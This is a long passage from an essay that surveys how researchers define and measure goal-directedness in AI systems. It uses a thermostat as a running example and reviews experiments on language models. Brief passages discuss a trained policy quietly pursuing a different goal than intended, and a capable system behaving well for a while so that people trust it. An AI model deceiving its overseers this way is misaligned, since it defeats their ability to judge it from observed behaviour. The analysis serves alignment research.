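Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead considers a controller together with whatever it acts on. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states (the "basin of attraction") to a much smaller set of target states, and that still gets there if something disturbs it on the way.

Builders shut in with their materials and a blueprint are an optimizing system, because if someone takes down a wall, the builders put it back up. Moving billiard balls are not, because if someone nudges one, they come to rest in a different arrangement. A capped bottle of water isn't one either, since a drop outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

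A house with a working thermostat clearly qualifies. The model house from the comparison with the predictive controller has a 6 kW heater and loses 0.25 kW for each degree of difference between the room and the air outside. If it is 5 °C outside, the room will end up cycling between 19.5 and 20.5 °C whether it starts at 10 °C or 30 °C. If somebody leaves a window open for ten minutes, the room cools and then returns to that range. But the basin is limited, because the heater can keep the room at most 24 degrees warmer than the air outside. If the temperature outside stays below −4.5 °C, the room leaves the target range.

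But the house also qualifies without a working thermostat. If it is 5 °C outside, the room ends up at 29 °C with the heater stuck on, or at 5 °C with no heater, whatever temperature it starts at. Flint accepts cases like these, such as a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley, and says that optimization is a matter of degree. It depends on how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. If the temperature outside drops to 0 °C, the room with the stuck heater settles at 24 °C, while the room with the thermostat stays in its usual range. If it is still 5 °C outside but someone leaves a window open permanently, raising the heat loss to 0.35 kW per degree, the room with the stuck heater settles at about 22 °C, and the room with the thermostat again stays in its usual range.

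Flint also considers how easily someone could give a system a new target. No tiny change will make the ball roll to a different spot, but someone can redirect a robot by changing a few bits of its memory. The thermostat is also easy to redirect, because a small turn of the dial brings the room to a different temperature. Flint suggests that being this easy to redirect may be a sign of something like an agent.

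Flint thinks that questions such as which part of the house is the agent may have no answer. The researcher Daniel Filan asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person would make none without it. Flint replied that the person and the economy together are an optimizing system, and that the liver is a necessary part of it. Asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether a car's fuel pump moves the car. By the same reasoning, the thermostat, the boiler and the boiler's fuel supply are all necessary parts of a system that keeps the room at 20 °C.

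In a comment on *The ground of optimization*, Shah proposed that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that task. By this definition, a thermostat added to a house with a boiler solves the task of keeping the room at 20 °C. But so does a boiler added to a house that has only a thermostat, and few people would say that the boiler has that goal.

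López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that returning to a stable state is not enough for agency. They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave in a stable or recurrent way. A thermostat gets its function from a user or designer, whereas the processes inside a cell keep the cell going. In their theory of biological agency, a goal-directed system tends to maintain the conditions for its own survival. A thermostat does not meet this condition, because a cold room does it no harm. Neither would a chess program, or an AI that pursued a dangerous aim without regard for its own survival.

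In a comment on *Selection vs Control*, the researcher Adam Shimi called search "internal optimization" and Flint's optimizing systems "external optimization", and suggested that the first always implies the second. Another reader replied that a search relies on a model of the world, and that if the model is wrong, the system may not optimize anything outside itself. This would happen to the planning controller if someone connected it to a cooler without changing its model.

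### Replacing the heater with a cooler

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

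Their main example is a mouse on ice. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, and otherwise on the left. The mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, it has a 30% chance of getting the cheese. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips to the side it didn't choose 75% of the time, choosing left gives it a 70% chance. A mouse that is after the cheese, and has had time to learn about the ice, will then start choosing left.

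A further test shows which outcomes the mouse wants as ends in themselves. Suppose the experimenters make the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. If it then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. MEG often can't distinguish between linked outcomes in this way.

Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. When the room falls below 19.5 °C, the thermostat closes its switch as before, which now makes the room colder, so the switch stays closed. In the model house, with 5 °C outside, a 6 kW cooler would take the room towards −19 °C. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known it would cool the room, they would probably have designed it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together,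 as an agent.

*Agents and Devices* has difficulty with a single on-off decision because every possible policy has a very short description. The test has an advantage here because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, even a simple policy may or may not adapt. A system can also pass the test without search. Suppose a manufacturer adds a circuit that reverses the thermostat's switch whenever the room has moved away from the target for three hours. If someone connects this thermostat to a cooler on a hot day, it will leave the cooler off at first, then reverse itself and bring the room down to 20 °C. It passes the test, although reversing the switch is its only way of adapting and would not help if someone moved the cooler to another room. Passing the test for one change in consequences is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to pursue a goal.

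The planning controller is harder to classify. If the heater starts cooling instead of heating, the controller will go on making plans for a heater until someone corrects its model, and will then choose different plans. Kenton and colleagues require that the agent be aware of the change, so the classification depends on whether correcting the controller's model counts as making it aware.

### Trained systems that no longer learn

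The same test excludes many AI systems. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a policy by trial and error and often freeze it before use. Most such policies would behave differently in a changed world only if someone retrained them there. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but usually not the finished policy. They consider this an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

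That is a reasonable account of where the goal came from, and it resembles Dretske's view that the purpose behind a thermostat's wiring is the engineer's. It is less useful for judging what a finished system will do, because after training only the frozen policy acts, and its goal may differ from the one the training process pursued. For example, if engineers retrained the system from the red-door mazes with blue doors, it would learn to go to those, so the system and its training process together pass the test for pursuing doors. But the frozen policy may be pursuing red things. Testing only the combination would miss the mismatch that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

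Frozen weights don't always prevent adaptation. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, but if it is told in its instructions that the commands for left and right have been swapped, it may well adjust. It then passes the test, provided that reading the instructions counts as becoming aware of the change. So the test excludes fewer current systems than the verdict on frozen policies suggests. But we could also describe the model as following one fixed policy that maps instructions and observations to actions, so whether it adapts depends on what we call its policy.

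Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model of the house leaves out the householder's comfort, the test will identify the air temperature as the goal. They also discuss a learning system in which one part chooses actions and another predicts how good those actions will be. With all the variables included, the test finds two agents with different objectives, but a coarser description contains only one agent.

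### Four choices about the thermostat

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices like these. They begin with a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that nobody can check any of these conditions without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. They call the four choices together a reference frame. For the thermostat, the choices could go like this:

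| Condition | A choice that favours agency | A choice that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | around the thermostat and boiler, which together heat the room | around the metal strip, which only bends |
| Source of action | consider only the switch and the room, so that heating starts at the switch | include the engineer who decided what the switch would do |
| Goal | count any result that the device reliably produces | count a goal only if it predicts more than a short rule does |
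| Adaptivity | count any change in output when the temperature changes | count only a change in the rule |

Abel and colleagues use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick to show that boundaries are a matter of choice, since we can treat the stick as part of the person or the surroundings. They illustrate the source of action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. They rely on Kenton and colleagues for the claim that what counts as the source depends on the choice of variables.

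Their argument about goals is a version of the emptiness problem. They say one could attribute the goal "set the temperature to 20°" even to a broken thermostat that always gives that output, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. We can also call a policy either adaptive or fixed, because it changes its output when its input changes but always gives the same output for the same input.

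The proposal's main weakness is that it includes no rule for choosing a frame. Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of frames for later work and say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One candidate they mention, taken from Dennett, is the frame's usefulness for prediction or explanation.

### A definition from 2026

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. They propose a condition that any agent must meet, though meeting it may not be enough. It depends on which of three classes a system belongs to:

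- Class I systems turn their current input directly into an output and have no memory.
- Class II systems also respond to past inputs, but they do so by a fixed rule.
- Class III systems change their own rule as a result of what they have done.

Only a Class III system can be an agent. If T is the rule that turns an input I into a response R, and G is a further rule that updates T, then apart from random noise

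R(t) = T_t[I(t)] and T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R(t))

Kagan and colleagues say that the thermostat fails, but they put it in two classes. They list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is engineers' slang for a controller that switches fully on or off. The thermostat in their simulation switches on a fixed schedule whatever its input, which makes it more like a timer. A bimetallic thermostat with a gap between its switching temperatures belongs in Class II, because what it does at 20 °C depends on whether the room was last too hot or too cold.

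One can even describe a thermostat so that it fits Class III. While the heater is off, the thermostat's rule is to switch it on below 19.5 °C, and while the heater is on, the rule is to switch it off above 20.5 °C. Each response therefore determines the next rule, as the equations require. Kagan and colleagues would presumably reply that this is one fixed rule plus a memory of the switch's position, which is what they say about a similar electronic component. That description is more natural, but the equations don't require it. Someone still has to decide whether the switch's position belongs to the memory or to the rule, so this definition has the same problem that Abel and colleagues raised about adaptivity.

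Other writers in 2026 classified the thermostat differently. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats agency as a matter of degree and puts the thermostat, which "pursues a temperature", at the low end, below a chess engine and a human being. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires an agent to have perception, intent, constraints, feedback and some way of weighing what matters in its situation. The thermostat is not an agent on this definition because it lacks the last of these.

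### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can. They argue partly by varying the mouse example that MacDermott and colleagues used to explain MEG. In "No Cheese", there is no cheese to find, so no strategy is better than any other, and a mouse that wants cheese may as well wander at random. In "The Cheese-Craving Stone", a stone that can't move takes the mouse's place. In "The Black Hole Collector", a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

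Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, without further qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG gives such cases a score of 0, because when every option has the same utility, the best prediction is a coin toss. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that MacDermott and colleagues proved this. They answer that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get when there is no cheese, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards it. That is true, but only because none of them has any measurable goal-directedness towards it. For the black hole, the score depends on whether the model records only where the mouse ends up or also how it got there.

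MEG can't distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that lacks the means to achieve it. If someone cuts the wires between a thermostat and its boiler, the thermostat scores 0 for comfort, just like a device that switches at random. But only the thermostat would control the temperature if someone reconnected the wires. Rajcic and Søgaard mention that Everitt and colleagues try to separate the two cases by estimating a system's capabilities and comparing its behaviour with the best it could do with them.

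Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a neural network's goals can be found by examining its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They then trained other programs, called probes, to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. A simple probe and a more flexible one both did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the probes may have been at fault, but they argue that the deeper reason is that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, so goals leave no distinctive mark on the weights.

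This is weak evidence that there was nothing to find. The networks only sorted points, which is a minimal example of having a goal. Testing each network on points from both tasks would also have shown which task it had learned, so the probes missed a fact about each network. Similarly, if half of a thousand thermostats of different makes were set to 18 °C and half to 22 °C, a probe given many measurements of their metal parts and memory chips might never learn to tell the two groups apart, although every thermostat would have a definite setting. The experiment does suggest that a probe that works on one kind of system may fail on another. Arghal and colleagues had more success with a single language model, but they looked at its activity while it moved through the maze, not at its weights.

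Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They don't object to using such measures as practical tools, as long as the assumptions are clear. Their position is less radical than denying objective measurement, because how well a given model fits a given system is an objective matter.

### Does dependence on a frame make the verdict arbitrary?

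The thermostat's score depends on the observer's choice of boundary, set of outcomes and standard of chance, but once those are chosen, the score is not a matter of opinion. Speed depends on a frame of reference in the same way. A suitcase on a train may be at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the platform, and both are facts. Dennett's mild realism has the same structure, since we choose which stance to take, but how well it predicts a system's behaviour is a matter of fact.

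Theories of agency are less developed than this comparison with physics suggests. Physicists have formulas for converting a speed from one frame to another, and they know which quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues offer nothing like this for agency. Saying that a thermostat is an agent in some frame also means very little if a rock is also an agent in some frame.

In practice, the reason for asking often determines the frame. Someone who wants to know whether a finished AI system could get around an obstacle should consider the system without its designers, who may not be there to redesign it. Judged this way, a thermostat fails the adaptation test. Someone who wants to know why closing the switch turns on a heater and not a bell has to include the designers, and the thermostat and designers together pass. A householder who only wants to know when the heater will come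 on can use any goal that predicts it. These three conclusions are compatible because they concern different questions.

The main danger is that people may change what they mean by "agent" partway through an argument. For example, someone might call an AI an agent because a goal predicts its behaviour in familiar conditions, and then conclude that it will find a new way to reach that goal when the usual one stops working. This doesn't follow, because a goal also predicts a thermostat's behaviour in familiar conditions, yet a thermostat won't find another way to heat the room if the heater breaks.

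## Whether past behaviour shows how a system will act in new situations

People who ask whether an AI has a goal usually want to know how it will act in situations where nobody has observed it. Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether a behavioural definition can help predict this.

### What is the definition for?

Adam Shimi began with questions people ask about goal-directed AI, such as whether it would be dangerous and whether an AI without goals could compete with it. The answers depend only on what the systems do. If two systems behave alike in every situation, they are equally dangerous, so Shimi wanted to call them equally goal-directed. On this view, a system's internal structure matters because it helps people predict what the system will do in new situations.

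Richard Ngo replied that we are much better at reasoning about what a system believes and wants than at sorting behaviour into abstract categories. Ngo also doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behaved alike but thought differently, except by using something like Block's impossibly large lookup table. Ngo gave the analogy of a rocket builder who checks that an engine is longer than a door handle, and is told that the two would be the same length at the speed of light. The builder doesn't need a concept of length that covers that case.

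Ngo's best example is AlphaGo. The full program looks ahead through many possible games and picks moves that do well in them. Its value network, which estimates how good a position is, can play well on its own without looking ahead. It would be hard to tell from the moves which of the two is playing, but knowing this helps to predict what it will do in positions nobody has tried.

But if the program and the network play differently in some positions, their behaviour is not the same, and Shimi can call one of them more goal-directed without contradiction. The example shows that looking inside a system is a good way to learn about its behaviour, which Shimi had already accepted. After more discussion, Shimi took Ngo to mean that behaviour is what matters, but that nobody can learn the relevant facts from it without assuming something about how the system thinks.

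Shimi's later post *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* says that what we care about is "a range of possible behaviors", some of them dangerous, and that researchers still can't say which behaviours fall in that range. Even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that make a system behave in a certain way. The post also accepts that checking whether a system is goal-directed probably requires knowing its structure, because there may be no other practical way to find out what it will do.

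Another participant objected that the most important goal-directed systems are people, since alignment aims to build AI that does what people want. That purpose may need a different definition of goal-directedness. Someone who keeps failing to give up smoking behaves much like someone who is happy to smoke, and an AI meant to help them has to tell them apart.

### Why would the pattern continue?

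Rohin Shah thought that the intentional stance explains what people mean by an agent, but that it can't support the argument that AI is dangerous. According to that argument, an AI will do something new and terrible once deployed, because it has the wrong goal. If having a goal means only that we have been able to predict the AI's behaviour so far by taking the intentional stance, then those predictions have worked only in situations that didn't involve a catastrophe, and we would still need a reason to expect them to hold in one that did. Shah thought the reason would have to come from other evidence, such as the AI's internal workings, trends across earlier systems, or the kinds of solution that training tends to produce.

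One answer is to require that the intentional model also hold in new situations. Saying that an AI wants something then includes a claim about what it would do in circumstances nobody has seen, and this claim may be false. Facts about how the AI works and how it was trained are then evidence for the claim and need not be part of the definition.

This saves the behavioural definition, but Shah's point about evidence still holds. Suppose a householder has correctly predicted a thermostat's behaviour for ten winters by assuming that it wants the room at 20 °C. The householder then puts a television directly below it, which warms the thermostat as McCarthy's candle does, and the room gets cold. Someone could have predicted this by also assuming that the thermostat believes whatever its strip indicates, but they would have needed to know about the strip.

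A reader of *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* raised the harder case of a capable system that could behave in almost any way for a while to deceive people. Shimi replied that the system would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it, but wasn't sure that anyone could detect the deception. If so, the definition still holds, because the later behaviour counts too, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide today whether to trust the system.

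### Two models of the world behind the same behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out mathematically how much an observer can infer about an AI's choices in a new environment. Their assumptions all make the observer's job easier. They assume that the AI acts as if it had a causal model of its surroundings and picked whatever that model rates best. They also assume that the AI is right about the effects of its actions in its training environment, and that the observer can see the results of every action there.

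Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Someone wants to use it for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that the AI might have, which give these success rates:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
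| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models predict the same frequency for every combination of treatment, blood pressure and result in ordinary patients. Their predictions for the new patients can still differ because a hidden factor, such as a person's attitude to health, affects both blood pressure and the result. The AI will give the new patients treatment B if it has the first model and treatment A if it has the second, but its earlier behaviour doesn't show which one it has.

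Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. If the AI knows nothing else about the patient and treatment either succeeds or fails, their condition for ruling out A simplifies to

P_B(success and new level) + P_A(failure and new level) > 1

Each term is the share of training patients on that treatment who had both that result and the blood pressure that the second drug produces. Here the terms are 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6, so the observer can't rule out A. The sum for B is only 0.2. Neither term can be larger than the share of patients who already had that blood pressure. So unless more than half of the training patients were already in the "new" situation, the observer can't rule out anything.

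An AI's choices are harder to predict from its past behaviour if it has learned to pursue a substitute for the result its designers wanted. In the example, the AI's estimate of how much better B is than A for the new patients could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. If the AI pursues a substitute that is present in at least 90% of real successes, the range that Bellot and colleagues can guarantee widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the AI knows that something about the patients has changed but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

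These are worst cases, in which the AI might have any causal model that fits. An observer can predict more if they have seen the AI do well in several environments, or if they know something about how the variables affect one another. But the example strongly supports Shah, because even an observer who knows exactly what the AI is trying to achieve may be unable to predict what it will do.

### Xu's conjectures

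Mark Xu's *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* treats behavioural and mechanistic goal-directedness as separate properties and examines when they occur together. A system is behaviourally goal-directed if describing it as pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour better than other descriptions do. It is mechanistically goal-directed if this description predicts its internal workings, which roughly means that we can separate the system into a goal and a process that pursues it.

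Xu compares this to the distinction between deterministic and nondeterministic finite automata, which are simple abstract machines that read symbols one at a time and move between a fixed set of states. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if any possible route ends in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same strings, but the equivalent may be far larger. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs only 11 states to accept the strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1. A deterministic one needs 1,024, because its state has to record the last ten symbols.

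The strings a machine accepts aren't enough to determine whether it is nondeterministic. Xu calls a machine behaviourally nondeterministic if what it accepts is simpler to describe with a nondeterministic machine, and mechanistically nondeterministic if it actually works that way. A deterministic machine with 1,024 states that accepts the same strings as a nondeterministic machine with 11 is nondeterministic in behaviour but not in mechanism. Similarly, the shortest description of a heating controller's behaviour may be that it plans, even if it only looks up stored plans.

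Xu conjectures that behavioural goal-directedness brings the mechanistic kind with it, given certain assumptions, such as that the goals are complicated enough and the environment is diverse enough. The conjecture has several parts:

- An agent that tends to achieve its goal optimizes explicitly. If it does so efficiently, it applies a lot of optimization, and if it does so reliably, its way of optimizing is robust.
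- An agent that seems to have a goal from a fairly narrow range represents that goal explicitly.
- If the goal carries over to new situations as people would like, the agent formulates it in high-level concepts.
- A goal that is large in scale and long-term is simple.

Xu doesn't argue that these claims are true, but lists questions that would have to be answered first. One is whether a collection of rules of thumb could reliably achieve complicated goals in diverse environments. Another is how much optimization such rules can store in advance. A program that solves mazes, for instance, might use good rules of thumb or a systematic search.

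Dennett's point about combinatorial explosion gives some support to the first part, since no system could store a separate answer for every situation in a diverse environment. But engineers can compress tables of answers, and nobody has shown that every compact method amounts to a search. The thermostat is not a counterexample to Xu's conjectures, because its goal is simple and it distinguishes only a few situations.

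### Adapting to change requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a result similar in spirit to Xu's conjectures, but about an agent's knowledge instead of its goals. A causal model describes which variables affect which others, and how strongly, so that someone can work out what would happen if they changed one of them. The agent in the theorem sees some of the variables and makes one decision. The main assumptions are:

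- The decision doesn't affect the variables that determine how good it is. Diagnosis is like this, since naming a disease doesn't alter it.
- The best policy isn't the same for all versions of the environment, so the agent sometimes has to adapt.
- The agent does well after a wide range of changes. Someone tells it what has changed, and it must cope without retraining. The changes include fixing any variable at some value, shifting it, and random mixtures of these.

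Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such tasks, the policy of an agent that always makes the best decision determines the full causal model of everything that affects the result. If the agent falls slightly short of the best, its policy determines an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these changes.

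We can extract the model by finding the point at which a change in the environment makes the agent switch decisions. Suppose a doctor must say whether each patient has an infection, without examining anyone. The share of patients who are infected, p, is unknown to us. We tell the doctor that a treatment has cured a random fraction c of the infected patients. A doctor who wants to be right as often as possible will say "infected" until the share still infected, (1 − c)p, falls to ½. If the answer switches when c reaches 0.375, then p must be 0.8. By asking about many other changes, we can also learn how the variables affect one another, including variables the doctor never sees.

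The theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat, or even to a heating controller that plans, because their decisions change the temperature of the room. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction. But the theorem still wouldn't apply to the thermostat because it doesn't adapt, as the example of the cooler showed.

### Reading a model of the world from an agent's choices

A later theorem, in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that take instructions and whose actions affect their surroundings. An instruction might be to reach one state and then another, or to complete either of two such sequences. An instruction's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent can see the current state, and every state is reachable from every other.

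The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its failure rate is δ, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, on every instruction up to depth n. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

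If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an agent that can handle 101 steps, and 0.0075 for one that can handle 10,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have an error below 0.08 if it can handle 1,001 steps.

The proof gives a way to extract the estimate, by making the agent choose between two incompatible tasks. For a heating system that could take such instructions, it would go like this:

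1. Pick a probability to estimate, such as the chance P that heating a cold room for ten minutes makes it comfortable.
2. Tell the system to heat the cold room on 100 occasions, and to aim either for at most k successes or for more than k.
3. Require its first action to show which it is aiming for, for example by turning the heater on for "at most k" and off for "more than k".
4. Repeat this with different values of k.

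A capable system will aim for whichever result is more likely. If it switches from aiming for "more than k" to aiming for "at most k" when k reaches 70, then P is about 0.7. Anyone could calculate P from the policy without visiting the house, so the policy must contain that information.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on agents with different amounts of experience in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some instructions, which violates the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

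Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A large enough table of good answers would satisfy the theorem without any search. The method also starts from goals that someone gives the agent and works out facts about the world, so it can't show what the agent would pursue if left to itself.

In this theorem, "world model" means only a set of approximately correct probabilities that someone could calculate from the policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, including generative video models and learned simulators.

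*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly see. It also showed that simpler instructions are enough. In the original method, the instruction "at most 70 successes in 100" offers a choice of about 10³⁰ sequences, whereas the new proof needs only instructions that offer a choice of two. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which are unlikely to be nearly optimal at every instruction of the original kind.

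### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Even if such an agent is perfect at every immediate goal, its policy doesn't determine the transition probabilities at all, because the agent only has to know which action is best. For example, if a cold room never warms up by itself, heating is the best way to make it comfortable whether heating works 1% of the time or 99%.

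The method can't be used on a thermostat. The dial changes its target temperature, but nobody can instruct it to make the room warm and then cool, or to choose between two sequences of temperatures, and the method needs such instructions. It also couldn't be used on a device with one fixed long-term goal, since the theorem requires good performance on many goals.

### What the good regulator theorem doesn't show

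An older theorem seems to imply that the thermostat has a model after all. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, wrote that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* uses the thermostat as an example, with changes in the outside temperature as the disturbance.

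Conant and Ashby prove much less than their title claims. They call a regulator good if it makes the result as predictable as possible, and they show that a good regulator that is no more complicated than necessary always responds the same way to the same state of the system. Richens and colleagues object that this response could be the same for every state. If it is always 5 °C outside, a heater stuck on will bring the model house to 29 °C every time. The result is perfectly predictable, so the stuck heater is a good regulator, and its constant response counts as a "model" of the house.

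The stronger reading is still in use. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that the theorem is no evidence for machine consciousness, but accepts that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense". The bend of the thermostat's strip varies with the temperature, as a thermometer's reading does, but nobody could work out from either how quickly the room would warm up. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) also doubts that the theorem applies to neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

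Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a replacement for the original good regulator theorem in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They showed that whenever an agent performs a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model. The model may be trivial, and it is part of a stance the observer can choose to take, not a property of the agent alone. This fits the thermostat well, but because the result is about interpretation, it doesn't help anyone find out what is inside the device.

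### Early tests on trained systems

Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* was one of the first attempts to measure goal-directedness in a language model. It compares two ways of producing a policy, such as choosing one at random and finding a nearly optimal one for a random reward function. A policy's goal-directedness is how many times more likely the second method is to produce it than the first. Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio with a classifier, a program that learns to tell which method produced a policy. If the classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from the second method, the score is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

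Researchers generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, and found optimal policies for half of them and random policies for the rest. The most useful clue to a policy's goal-directedness was how often it stayed in the same state. Policies that scored as more goal-directed stayed put less often and visited states from which they could reach more others. This clue fits poorly with a thermostat-like goal, which a system achieves by keeping things as they are.

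The next experiment used copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B trained on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and others from a single random token. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their activations, the numbers inside a network as it runs. When tested on models trained on different maths problems, it ranked those trained on one token highest, those trained on ten tokens next and those trained on every token lowest. This shows that training leaves detectable traces, but it is weak evidence about goals, because learning from fewer tokens doesn't obviously give a model more of a goal.

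### Do language models try as hard as they can?

Everitt and colleagues score a language model by comparing what it does with the best it could do with its abilities. They define its goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average score, R₀ is the average score for acting at random, and R_c is the best average score possible with the model's abilities. Suppose towers built by random choices average 15 cm, the model's towers could average 18 cm if it did its best, and they actually average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3.

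They gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with three, four or five simulated blocks, and ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, and it needed several measurements because a typical measurement of a 10 cm block was off by about 1 cm. To estimate R_c, the researchers tested how well the model measured single blocks, then simulated how well it would do in the full task if it measured just as carefully.

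Most models did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

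The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which is some evidence that the score captures a lasting property of each model. The score also differed from plain success. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

Everitt and colleagues assessed only how far the models pursued the goal in their instructions. A model that stopped measuring early may have been pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short. The team ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

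By this definition, a thermostat is fully goal-directed. It always uses its one ability, so R equals R_c and it scores 1. A thermostat with an inaccurate strip also scores 1, because the strip limits what it can do. A score that allows for ability is useful for comparing systems that can perform below their ability, which a thermostat cannot do.

### Comparing behaviour with what is inside

Arghal and colleagues' maze experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, published in 2026, provide both behavioural and structural evidence. The model's share of best moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes (7 by 7 squares) to 78.7% in the largest (15 by 15). Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the model was following the layout of the maze rather than a habit such as heading for one corner.

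A useless key did change the model's behaviour. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes through a maze, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned from games that keys lead to progress. Someone who had tested it only on mazes without keys would not have predicted the key's effect.

The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position, but it was poor at finding walls. The researchers used the reconstructed map to test whether the model's wrong moves made sense given a mistaken picture of the maze. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were best moves on the reconstructed map.

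That result supports the idea that many of the model's mistakes come from bad information rather than the lack of a goal. But the real maze predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map did (about 87% against 82.5%). Arghal and colleagues think this is because the probe's single best guess leaves out the model's uncertainty about where things are. When they allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did. However, allowing more positions also gives any move more chances to count as good, so this support is weaker than it seems.

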